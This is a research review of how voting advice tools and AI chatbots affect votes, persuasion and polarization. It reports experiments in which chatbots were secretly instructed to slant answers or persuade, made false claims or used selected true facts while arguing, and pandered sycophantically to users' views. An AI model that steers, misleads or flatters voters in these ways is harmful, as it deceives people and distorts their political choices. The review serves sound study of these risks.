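The effects on perceived closeness and on the likelihood of ever voting for the party were still statistically significant after the election, almost two weeks after people had used the tool, but the effect on actual votes was not. Among people who had been undecided beforehand, however, the advice raised the share voting for the top-ranked party by 6.7 percentage points. It had practically no effect on people who had already decided. Turnout did not change detectably in either group.

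When Germann and colleagues instead counted vote switching, as earlier researchers had, they found no effect even among undecided voters. This supports their explanation for some of the earlier null results, but it doesn't mean that all of those experiments missed a real effect, since several also had small samples.

The figure for undecided voters was significant at the usual 5% level, but it needs some caution because the researchers examined several subgroups and participants reported their own votes. If a quarter of voters were undecided, a 6.7-point effect would move fewer than two votes in a hundred overall. These votes would go to different parties, so any one party's total would usually change by even less.

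Germann and colleagues interpret the change in perceived closeness as an increase in knowledge. They measured whether people's beliefs moved toward the tool's ranking, which counts as knowledge only if the ranking is right. The tool used experts' judgments of party positions and a standard formula, so its advice was probably reasonable. But people might have moved just as far toward a slanted ranking. Whether the same result would be encouraging or worrying for AI advisors therefore depends on how good their advice is.

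Germann and colleagues ran a second experiment on the public version of the same VAA. They asked some users about their party preferences before showing the results and others afterwards, and analyzed about 29,000 people who had agreed to answer an extra question. The advice again moved preferences toward the top-ranked party, but by about half as much as in the paid survey. The researchers suspect that ordinary users were less attentive or understood the results less well. *Do Voting Advice Applications Affect Party Preferences?* reports field experiments in five European countries in which preferences also moved toward the advice, but the experiments measured only short-term effects.

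### What a first-place ranking does

*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before and after the 2024 European Parliament elections and invited a random half to use a VAA. It found no significant effect on turnout, vote switching or political knowledge. These findings may not contradict the British results, because only about 40% of the people invited used the tool. The knowledge questions also came several weeks after they used it, so participants could have learned something and then forgotten it.

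Frese and colleagues then compared how often VAA users voted for parties that had barely come first in their ranking and for parties that had barely missed first place. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. Similar tests at other points in the ranking, using people who had not seen any advice, showed no such increase. The researchers conclude that VAAs don't make people switch parties more often but help them switch to parties that suit them better.

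This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the comparison shows. A party one percentage point ahead of another fits the voter almost equally well, so choosing it for its rank adds very little to voter-party congruence. The jump does show that users respond to being told which party is first, even when its lead is tiny. A chatbot that names a single party and leaves out close alternatives could have the same influence with much less justification. The effect was stronger when the top two parties were ideologically different. Such parties can tie because each agrees with the voter on different questions, and the voter might weigh those questions differently from the formula.

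### Where information is most likely to matter

The British results suggest that advice is most likely to change a person's vote when they are undecided. Having no party seems to matter less. People who identified with a party revised their ratings of the parties as much as others did, which suggests that loyal voters don't simply ignore unwelcome information. They may still have voted for their usual party, since ratings can change a good deal without changing which party is rated highest. The young Americans without a party who learned about party positions from a chatbot hardly changed their preferences, so weak party ties alone are not enough for information to change a person's preferences.

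The number of realistic choices also matters. Under Britain's electoral system, small parties often have no chance of winning a voter's constituency, and about 14% of participants said they had voted tactically. When Germann and colleagues counted these people as voting for the party they preferred, the effect on support for the top-ranked party nearly doubled, from 1.6 to 3 points, and became statistically significant. They therefore expect larger effects in countries with proportional representation, where small parties can win seats more easily.

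Evidence from Cyprus, which has proportional representation, doesn't support that expectation. *The power of alignment* (Ioannidis, 2025) studied users of a popular VAA during the 2021 parliamentary election, asking some how they would vote before they saw their results and others afterwards. Seeing the results made people consider more parties but did not shift their voting intentions toward parties closer to their views. It also raised the share who intended to vote by up to 10 points, though this may not have lasted until election day. In the British survey, people with little interest in politics were also more likely to say, right after using the tool, that they would vote, but the effect soon disappeared.

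Information should also affect votes more when voters know little about the candidates. One of the Metaketa trials in Uganda sent people text messages about irregularities in local budgets. The messages affected votes for local councillors but not for the heads of district governments, who were better known. This result is only suggestive, because it was one of many in a project whose pooled effect was close to zero. It fits Bartels's finding that uninformed voting helps incumbents. A chatbot might make the most difference in contests with little-known challengers, if it could find reliable information about them.

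Referendums seem even more promising, because many voters begin the campaign with no opinion on the proposal. *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation* (Stadelmann-Steffen, Rajski and Ruprecht, 2022) tested a voting advice application a week before Switzerland's 2017 vote on a new energy law. The tool asked people to rate ten statements and the importance of each, then told them how far they agreed with the law's aims. The main comparison covered 633 people who had not yet voted. Among those who had been undecided ten weeks before the referendum, people who used the tool were less likely to remain undecided.

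This is weak evidence that the tool helped, because the result was significant only at the 10% level and a smaller difference between the groups existed before anyone used it. Stadelmann-Steffen and colleagues also found that people with higher agreement scores were more likely to intend to vote yes. But the scores summarized people's own opinions of the law, so they would probably have predicted votes even if nobody had seen them. Estimates of BallotBot's effects on votes in California were too imprecise to be conclusive.

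Voters also have to see why the information matters to them. *Vote advice applications increase young users' ideological knowledge* (Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,308 people aged 16 to 30 before Belgium's 2024 elections. Some used a general vote advice application (VAA), some used one designed for young people, and others used neither. The youth version had more questions about young people's lives, described current policy and gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then read a description of a fictional party and said whether it was left-wing or right-wing. Using a VAA, especially the youth version, helped them answer correctly.

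People with less education and political interest gained the most, but in Gilens's experiment, new facts had more influence on people who already knew a lot. Background and arguments may explain part of the difference, because a fact alone doesn't help much if someone doesn't know which policies it is relevant to. The Belgian researchers had to write those explanations in advance for one group of voters, whereas a chatbot can provide them for any question. But Jacobs and colleagues measured understanding rather than votes, so it remains unclear whether better explanations would also change more people's votes.

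## How far chatbots can move political opinions

Conversations with chatbots have moved political opinions further than flyers or voting advice applications usually have, but mainly when researchers told the chatbot to argue for one side. When chatbots explained ballot measures or party positions without taking sides, researchers found little or no clear effect on votes. An AI advisor should also avoid taking sides, but the persuasion experiments indicate how much influence it would have if its answers leaned one way, whether or not anyone intended that.

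### Experiments before real elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election, Canada's 2025 federal election, Poland's 2025 presidential election and a 2024 Massachusetts vote on legalizing psychedelic substances. In the three candidate experiments, people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (one leading candidate) to 100 (the other). They then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot instructed to support one of the two, chosen at random, and rated their preference again.

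More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. This is an average shift in preference, and someone whose support for Donald Trump falls from 90 to 86 will probably still vote for him. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day.

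| Election | Candidate | Extra share who would vote for the candidate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 points (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 points (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland, first round | Nawrocki | 6.3 points (2.2 to 10.3) |

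Each figure compares people whose chatbot supported the candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival, so it combines the effects of persuasion in both directions. Americans' answers changed less between the start and end of the conversation, by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the United States. Americans may have been less open to new arguments because they had been hearing about Trump for years.

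The American chatbots also made supporters somewhat more willing to vote. Among people who were less than certain to vote, their stated likelihood of voting was four to five points higher after talking to a chatbot on their own side than after talking to one on the other side. The turnout results in Canada and Poland were less consistent.

These are all intentions that people stated minutes after a conversation. Lin and colleagues added the American analysis of vote choice after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the preference scale. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Voters who expect neutral advice might be less guarded.

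### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models and their instructions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for an assigned side, and rated it again. On average, the chatbots moved opinions 9.4 points compared with a control group.

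| Change to the chatbot | Difference in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 |
| For open models, sending whichever draft reply a second model expects to persuade best | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 |

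Using facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other approach tested. Recasting arguments in terms of the listener's moral values, which persuasion research had recommended, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation across versions of the chatbot, but an experiment by Lin and colleagues provides some support for a causal link. When they told the Canadian chatbot to avoid facts, the rise in support for Pierre Poilievre shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no clear difference to the vote for Mark Carney or to the vote in Poland.

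The small gain from personalization contradicts the common fear that political AI will find the argument to which each voter is most vulnerable. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and it found no clear benefit from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their British experiments were very large, so they could detect differences that a smaller study would miss. Their estimate for personalization covers only what a profile of the person added. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to whatever objection the person has just typed, and that may be most of the tailoring it needs.

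Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

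The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Removing the false claims would therefore not necessarily make a one-sided chatbot less persuasive. A chatbot that has to keep producing facts for one side probably runs out of good ones and starts making false claims.

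*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at arguing for British policies in text chats. Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 14. None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI average, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

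The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one, as the debaters had done. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether people felt the persuader had lied, and people felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

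### Informing and steering

A chatbot's ability to produce many relevant claims on request makes it both useful to voters and persuasive. It informs a voter if it selects claims for their relevance to the voter's question, whichever side they support, but steers the voter if it selects them to lead to a conclusion that someone picked beforehand.

Suppose there are 20 equally important facts about rent control, ten on each side, and an advisor can include only ten in its answer. Suppose also that each fact moves a voter by 0.3 points, as in the British correlation, and that opposing facts cancel out. An answer with five facts from each side would not move the voter. Seven from one side and three from the other would move the voter by 1.2 points, and ten from one side would move them by 3 points, though all three answers would pass a fact-check.

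Quizzing people might not reveal the difference between these answers either. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people learned about as much from a chatbot that used accurate facts to argue for one side as from the normal version. People can learn true things from an advisor that is steering them, so a rise in political knowledge is not enough to show that the advisor is fair.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories and that the change lasted. This was encouraging because it suggested that people respond to good evidence even on subjects where they are thought to ignore it. But they may have been responding to a large amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was good. If so, a chatbot could also mislead them with selected facts.

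In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when the chatbot argued against it. About 23% of the claims the chatbot made while promoting theories were plainly false.

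In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims fell to 6%, and the average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of this improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the chatbot was asked to promote a theory truthfully but did not, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, its effect was 64% as large as before. The theories were overwhelmingly false, so a chatbot using mostly true claims could still move people considerably toward a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression.

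These results are partly reassuring. A correction immediately afterwards more than reversed the effect, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even when its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A conspiracy theory is usually true or false, so a chatbot that tries to be accurate has reason to stop defending a false one. But a rule against false statements would protect voters much less when they choose between parties, because that choice has no true or false answer and each party's supporters can list dozens of accurate facts in its favor.

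A slanted chatbot can also sway people through what it emphasizes. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot secretly instructed to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. Participants discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), and then played a mayor dividing money among four public services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

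The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version talked about security and the liberal version about fairness. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that describing defense spending in terms of particular values, without overt partisanship or misinformation, changed how 336 people set the defense budget.

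The experiment by Fisher and colleagues used an old model, GPT-3.5, and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. But its participants behaved like people consulting an advisor. On the obscure topics, 81% opened by asking what the topic was, and in the budget task almost half asked the chatbot for its opinion. About half of those with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of participants who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the slant gave some protection, and research cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that chatbots are less persuasive when people think the chatbots are politically biased.

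A change of opinion after using a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot steered the user. In the same experiment, the neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more favorable to policies that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing. Its explanations may have slightly favored these policies, or people may have liked the policies once they understood them. Ordinary chatbots can have similar effects without any hidden instructions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes shifts in opinion after simple questions about historical events. Dolan (2026) notes in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that this happened even when the answers were accurate. To tell whether an advisor is steering, researchers could compare its users' opinions with those of people who have read the best arguments from both sides.

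### Why effects could be small outside experiments

Field experiments on campaigns give good reason to expect chatbots to have less effect in real elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. One exception was contact long before election day, which had some effect when measured immediately, but the effect faded. Close to an election, most voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard from both sides, so one more message adds little.

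Kalla later helped run a field test of chatbots, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, one group got a version with secret instructions to argue, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Others kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

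Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed support by about 1 percentage point, an estimate that was not statistically significant, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

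The hidden version had few chances to work. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Overall, the group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less inclined to keep using it, which gives companies a commercial reason not to try this.

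Persuasion also fades. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later contest between AI and human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. It is still notable that a conversation of about 14 minutes had any effect after that long. But a chat in spring would probably have little effect on a vote in November unless the voter had more such conversations.

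A changed opinion may not lead to a changed vote, and none of the election experiments checked how people actually voted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions. The chatbots could move people to act, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting action. Opinions may matter more in voting, because marking a ballot takes less effort than taking up a new cause, at least for someone who was going to vote anyway.

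### Which doubts apply to an advisor that people consult

The field test shows that it is hard to work political persuasion into conversations about other topics. Its near-zero result is a poor guide to how a slanted answer would affect a voter who asks an advisor about the election, because that voter has already raised the subject.

A smaller test in the same project is more relevant to AI advisors because it compared slanted and balanced answers on a topic under discussion, although that topic, social media, is not an election issue. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to present a more positive view of it or to set out the pros and cons evenly. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about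 half the effect of the open argument about basic income and five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

Critics also object that researchers pay participants for their attention. This objection applies more to how many people an advisor reaches than to its effect on those who use it. In late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited in the field test, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. People who do ask give their attention by choice. Even the paid participants in the 2025 British experiments averaged seven exchanges, though they could stop after two without losing their basic fee.

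People who ask for voting advice may also differ from those who volunteer for surveys. The field test's researchers expect people who ask to be politically engaged, with opinions that are hard to change. But some will ask because they can't decide, and in Britain's 2024 election, undecided voters were the ones whose votes shifted after using a voting advice application. There is not yet good evidence on which group is larger.

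Opposing messages only partly protect voters from being swayed by an AI advisor. A campaign leaflet comes from a known side, and the other side sends its own, but a voter may take an advisor's answer as neutral and never look for a reply. A chatbot can give the opposing case in seconds, but the voter has to think to ask for it. The persuasive effect fades with time, but this helps less if people consult the advisor just before voting, when the effect is strongest, as a Californian might while filling in a mail ballot.

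Party loyalty is a stronger reason to expect small effects in general elections. It limits an advisor's influence as much as a leaflet's, and it is consistent with the modest shifts in the American experiment. It constrains persuasion much less in primaries and on ballot measures, where Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaign contact could persuade people. An advisor's slant would probably matter most in those contests too.

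## Whether knowledge widens or narrows political division

Political division has two parts that can change separately. Issue polarization is the distance between groups' policy opinions, and affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters. Researchers usually measure this dislike by asking people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting their rating of the other side from their rating of their own. Neighbors who disagree about taxes can still get along well, and groups can loathe each other despite having similar opinions. An AI advisor that gives accurate, balanced answers could therefore increase one kind and reduce the other.

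### Why informed voters disagree more

On contested issues, well-informed people on the left and right tend to be further apart than poorly informed ones. Drummond and Fischhoff found in 2017 that American liberals and conservatives who knew more science disagreed more about climate change and stem cell research. They found little sign of this for genetically modified food, which was not a partisan issue.

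This can happen even when everyone reasons well. The homeowners and renters in the earlier example moved apart as they learned more, presumably because they found out that their interests differ. People may also learn their party's position and adopt it, as Lenz found. A less flattering explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that suits their own side and look for faults in the rest. If that is the main cause, more information mostly helps partisans defend what they already think.

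In a 2006 study, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had American students rate the strength of arguments on both sides of gun control and affirmative action. In another task, the students chose which arguments to read, knowing only the source, such as the National Rifle Association. Although asked to be even-handed, they rated their own side's arguments as stronger and preferred sources they expected to agree with. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to think of objections. Students with strong opinions or good political knowledge tended to end up with more extreme views than they had at the start.

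Dan Kahan and colleagues looked at whether skill with numbers protects people from this. In a study first circulated in 2013, they showed some of their 1,111 American participants the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues asked participants to judge from a table of results whether a skin cream worked. The largest number in the table was the count of users who improved, which made the cream look effective. But 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, so the cream seems to have done harm. People who scored well on a math test were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. They were more likely to answer correctly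 when the right answer suited their politics, by an estimated margin of about 25 percentage points for people with weak math skills and 45 for people with strong ones. Skilled people apparently checked the arithmetic mainly when they disliked the obvious answer.

The finding about skill would be bad news for AI advisors, since a chatbot gives everyone more analytical skill, but it has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not reproduce it, and in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The tendency to judge evidence by its conclusion is better established, but it isn't always a fault. Someone with good reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime should scrutinize a table that suggests otherwise, just as a doctor should scrutinize a trial in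 which smoking improves health. The experiment can't easily separate what people wanted to be true from what they already had grounds to believe.

The strongest claim in this literature was that facts can backfire. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more likely to believe that the weapons had existed. Wood and Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any of them. Guess and Coppock ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and people's views generally moved toward the evidence whichever side they started on. If both sides move equally far in the same direction, everyone is better informed but the gap between them is unchanged.

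Fact-checks may also change beliefs without changing loyalties. During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan and colleagues corrected Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him stayed the same. So an AI advisor that gives accurate answers would probably not drive partisans further apart just by contradicting them, but it might not bring them together either.

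### When facts bring people together

The best-known evidence that informed discussion unites people comes from America in One Room, a gathering held in Texas in September 2019. The organizers brought together more than 500 registered voters, selected to resemble the American electorate, for a long weekend. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against proposals on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in small mixed groups with trained moderators and questioned experts and politicians. A comparison group of over 800 people answered the same surveys without attending.

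Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn published the results in 2021. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from about 83% to 59%. The parties moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most, so issue polarization fell. Affective polarization fell too. Democrats warmed to Republicans by about 12 points on the thermometer, and Republicans warmed to Democrats by about 14.

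These are large changes, but information was only part of the weekend. Participants also ate together and listened to strangers for hours, with a moderator keeping the conversation civil. People willing to give up a weekend for this may be more open-minded than most. An AI advisor can supply the briefing materials and perhaps stand in for the experts, but it can't supply the time spent with other participants.

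Correcting false beliefs about the other party's supporters seems to reduce hostility even when the two sides don't meet. Ahler and Sood (2018) found that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did, and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were. People who learned the real figures saw the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them. But facts may not be the most effective remedy. Voelkel et al. (2024) tested 25 short treatments on Americans, including a chatbot that corrected misperceptions about policy. The treatments that most reduced animosity either introduced sympathetic people from the other side or stressed an identity that both sides shared.

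### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Several experiments have used a chatbot in place of a political opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), American partisans talked to a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party. In one of the paper's five studies, 500 people first guessed how the other party's supporters would answer six questions about environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Republicans' answers averaged 3.7, mildly favorable, but Democrats guessed that Republicans were opposed. After ten minutes with the chatbot, participants' guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on average, and they felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. Warmth increased most among the participants whose guesses improved most.

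That study had no comparison group. In the next one, with 679 Democrats, one comparison group discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot and another played Space Invaders. Both groups rated Republicans at 17 on the thermometer, while people who had talked to the "Republican" chatbot rated them at 29. The effect on behavior was smaller. Offered a choice between three minutes with a real opponent and three minutes thinking about their own death, 67% of people who had discussed immigration with an opposing chatbot chose the opponent, compared with 61% of the cats-and-dogs group.

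In a final study with 1,104 Democrats, warmth again rose immediately, but the effect was no longer statistically significant a week later. When Lira Luttges and colleagues combined this study with the earlier one, a small effect remained, about a quarter as large as the immediate one.

The chatbot brought people together because the other party's views were closer to their own than they had thought. The chatbot's "Republican" scored 3.1 on the environmental questions, which was well below real Republicans but still more accurate than most Democrats' guesses. A Democrat who already knew the real figure would have been misinformed. An accurate advisor would reduce perceived division only where voters exaggerate their disagreement, and would increase it where they underestimate it.

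In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American partisans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. They independently varied whether the chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that claimed to share their party and agreed with them, which the researchers treat as the normal political conversation.

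| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | −9.6 points |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | −4.6 points |

Participants' own opinions did not measurably change, so actual issue polarization stayed the same even though people felt less hostile and thought the parties were closer. Talking with an opponent who agreed with them made people like the other party more, whereas talking with an ally who disagreed mostly made them like their own party less. Both count as lower affective polarization, though only the first involves new goodwill. A month later, nearly all of these effects had disappeared.

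This method could also mislead people. A Republican chatbot that agrees with a Democrat about tariffs may leave the impression that many Republicans do, even if few do. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a way to study how conversations work, not as a treatment for the public, which seems the right use for it.

The side a chatbot takes in an argument also matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 469 Americans to argue with GPT-5.1 about subjects such as voting by mail. Some defended their own opinion against the chatbot, while others argued against their own opinion and the chatbot defended it. Another 58 people wrote an essay without AI.

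People who heard the chatbot argue the other side moved further toward that side, and warmed more to those who held it, than people who argued the other side themselves while the chatbot defended their real opinion. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation on each measure. This was surprising because classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate makes people more open-minded. Zhu and colleagues think that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot defend their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. The AI conversations did not reduce affective polarization more than writing an essay, although the essay group was too small for a firm comparison. Two weeks later the gain in warmth had disappeared. Greater warmth also didn't increase support for democratic norms, which most participants already rated highly.

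### Tools that help people choose

Few people who consult an AI advisor about how to vote will ask it to play an opponent, so the most relevant experiment is one that tested an AI voter guide during the 2024 campaign. The guide answered from the database of Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and the 2,474 participants were eligible voters in California and Texas. According to Stanford Impact Labs, users of the guide reported a stronger intention to vote, less partisan animosity, and a closer match between their candidates and their policy preferences than people who used whatever election source they preferred. Participants also reported more positive feelings toward the other party's supporters.

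This is encouraging evidence on affective polarization, because the guide only answered questions about the ballot and wasn't meant to reduce hostility. But the comparison group chose its own sources, and some people may have read partisan material that made them angrier. If so, the guide may only have kept its users from reading such material. This is still the relevant comparison for a real election, since voters who don't ask a chatbot will get their information elsewhere. The better match with candidates may reflect changed opinions instead of changed votes. Warmth faded quickly in the other experiments, so the drop in animosity may not have lasted until the votes were counted.

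Evidence from voting advice applications is weaker. In *Voting Advice Applications and Their Impact on Ideological and Affective Polarization*, Walder, Fivaz and Schwarz (2026) studied 2,573 Swiss voters during the 2023 national election and invited a random 1,727 of them to use Smartvote, which matches voters to individual candidates. There was good reason to expect an effect, because the first 20 candidates on a user's list came from seven parties on average, and most users saw few or no candidates from the party they had planned to vote for.

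The researchers measured affective polarization by how much a person's ratings of six parties differed. They had no direct measure of issue polarization. Instead they compared how extreme people's chosen party was with the one they had intended to choose, and this can change without any change of opinion. The estimates based on the random invitation showed no significant effect on either measure, and those for affective polarization pointed toward an increase. Comparisons between users and non-users mostly pointed toward a decrease, which is why Walder and colleagues report partial evidence of a benefit. But users had been less polarized to begin with, so these comparisons deserve little weight. The randomized estimates could also have missed a small effect, since only 51% of the invited group used a voting advice application and 21% of the others did too. (Fivaz and Schwarz are co-founders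 of Smartvote.)

### How sycophancy could reverse the gains

In the experiments where chatbots reduced division, researchers had told the chatbots to speak for the other side or to answer from nonpartisan data. Ordinary users choose their own questions, and a sycophantic chatbot will lean toward the answer the user seems to want. If one voter asks why a new housing law would lower rents and a neighbor asks why it would fail, each gets four good reasons, which may all be true.

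Suppose the first voter starts out 60% sure that the law would lower rents and the neighbor 40% sure. Suppose also that each reason, if it came from a fair search, should multiply the odds in its favor by 1.5. The first voter's odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, so after four reasons they are

1.5 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 7.6

which is a probability of 88%. By the same arithmetic the neighbor falls to 12%. The two were 20 points apart and are now 76 points apart, although neither has learned anything about which of them is right. If each had heard two reasons from each side, they would have stayed at 60% and 40%. The mistake is to treat selected evidence as a fair sample. A voter who knew that the chatbot would find four reasons for anything would not have moved at all.

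A non-political experiment shows people making this mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An unmodified GPT model made people less likely to find the rule and more confident, which was much the same effect as that of a model instructed to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess.

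Chatbots also tend to agree with users on subjects other than politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in political conversations. A third AI model played users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

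The range probably overstates how much a chatbot panders to a voter who asks a simple question. Bisbee and colleagues instructed the simulated users to debate the chatbot and try to win it over, so the figure partly measures how easily a chatbot gives way under pressure. But many people do argue with chatbots, and those with the strongest views may be the most likely to. Pandering was strongest with the most extreme simulated users.

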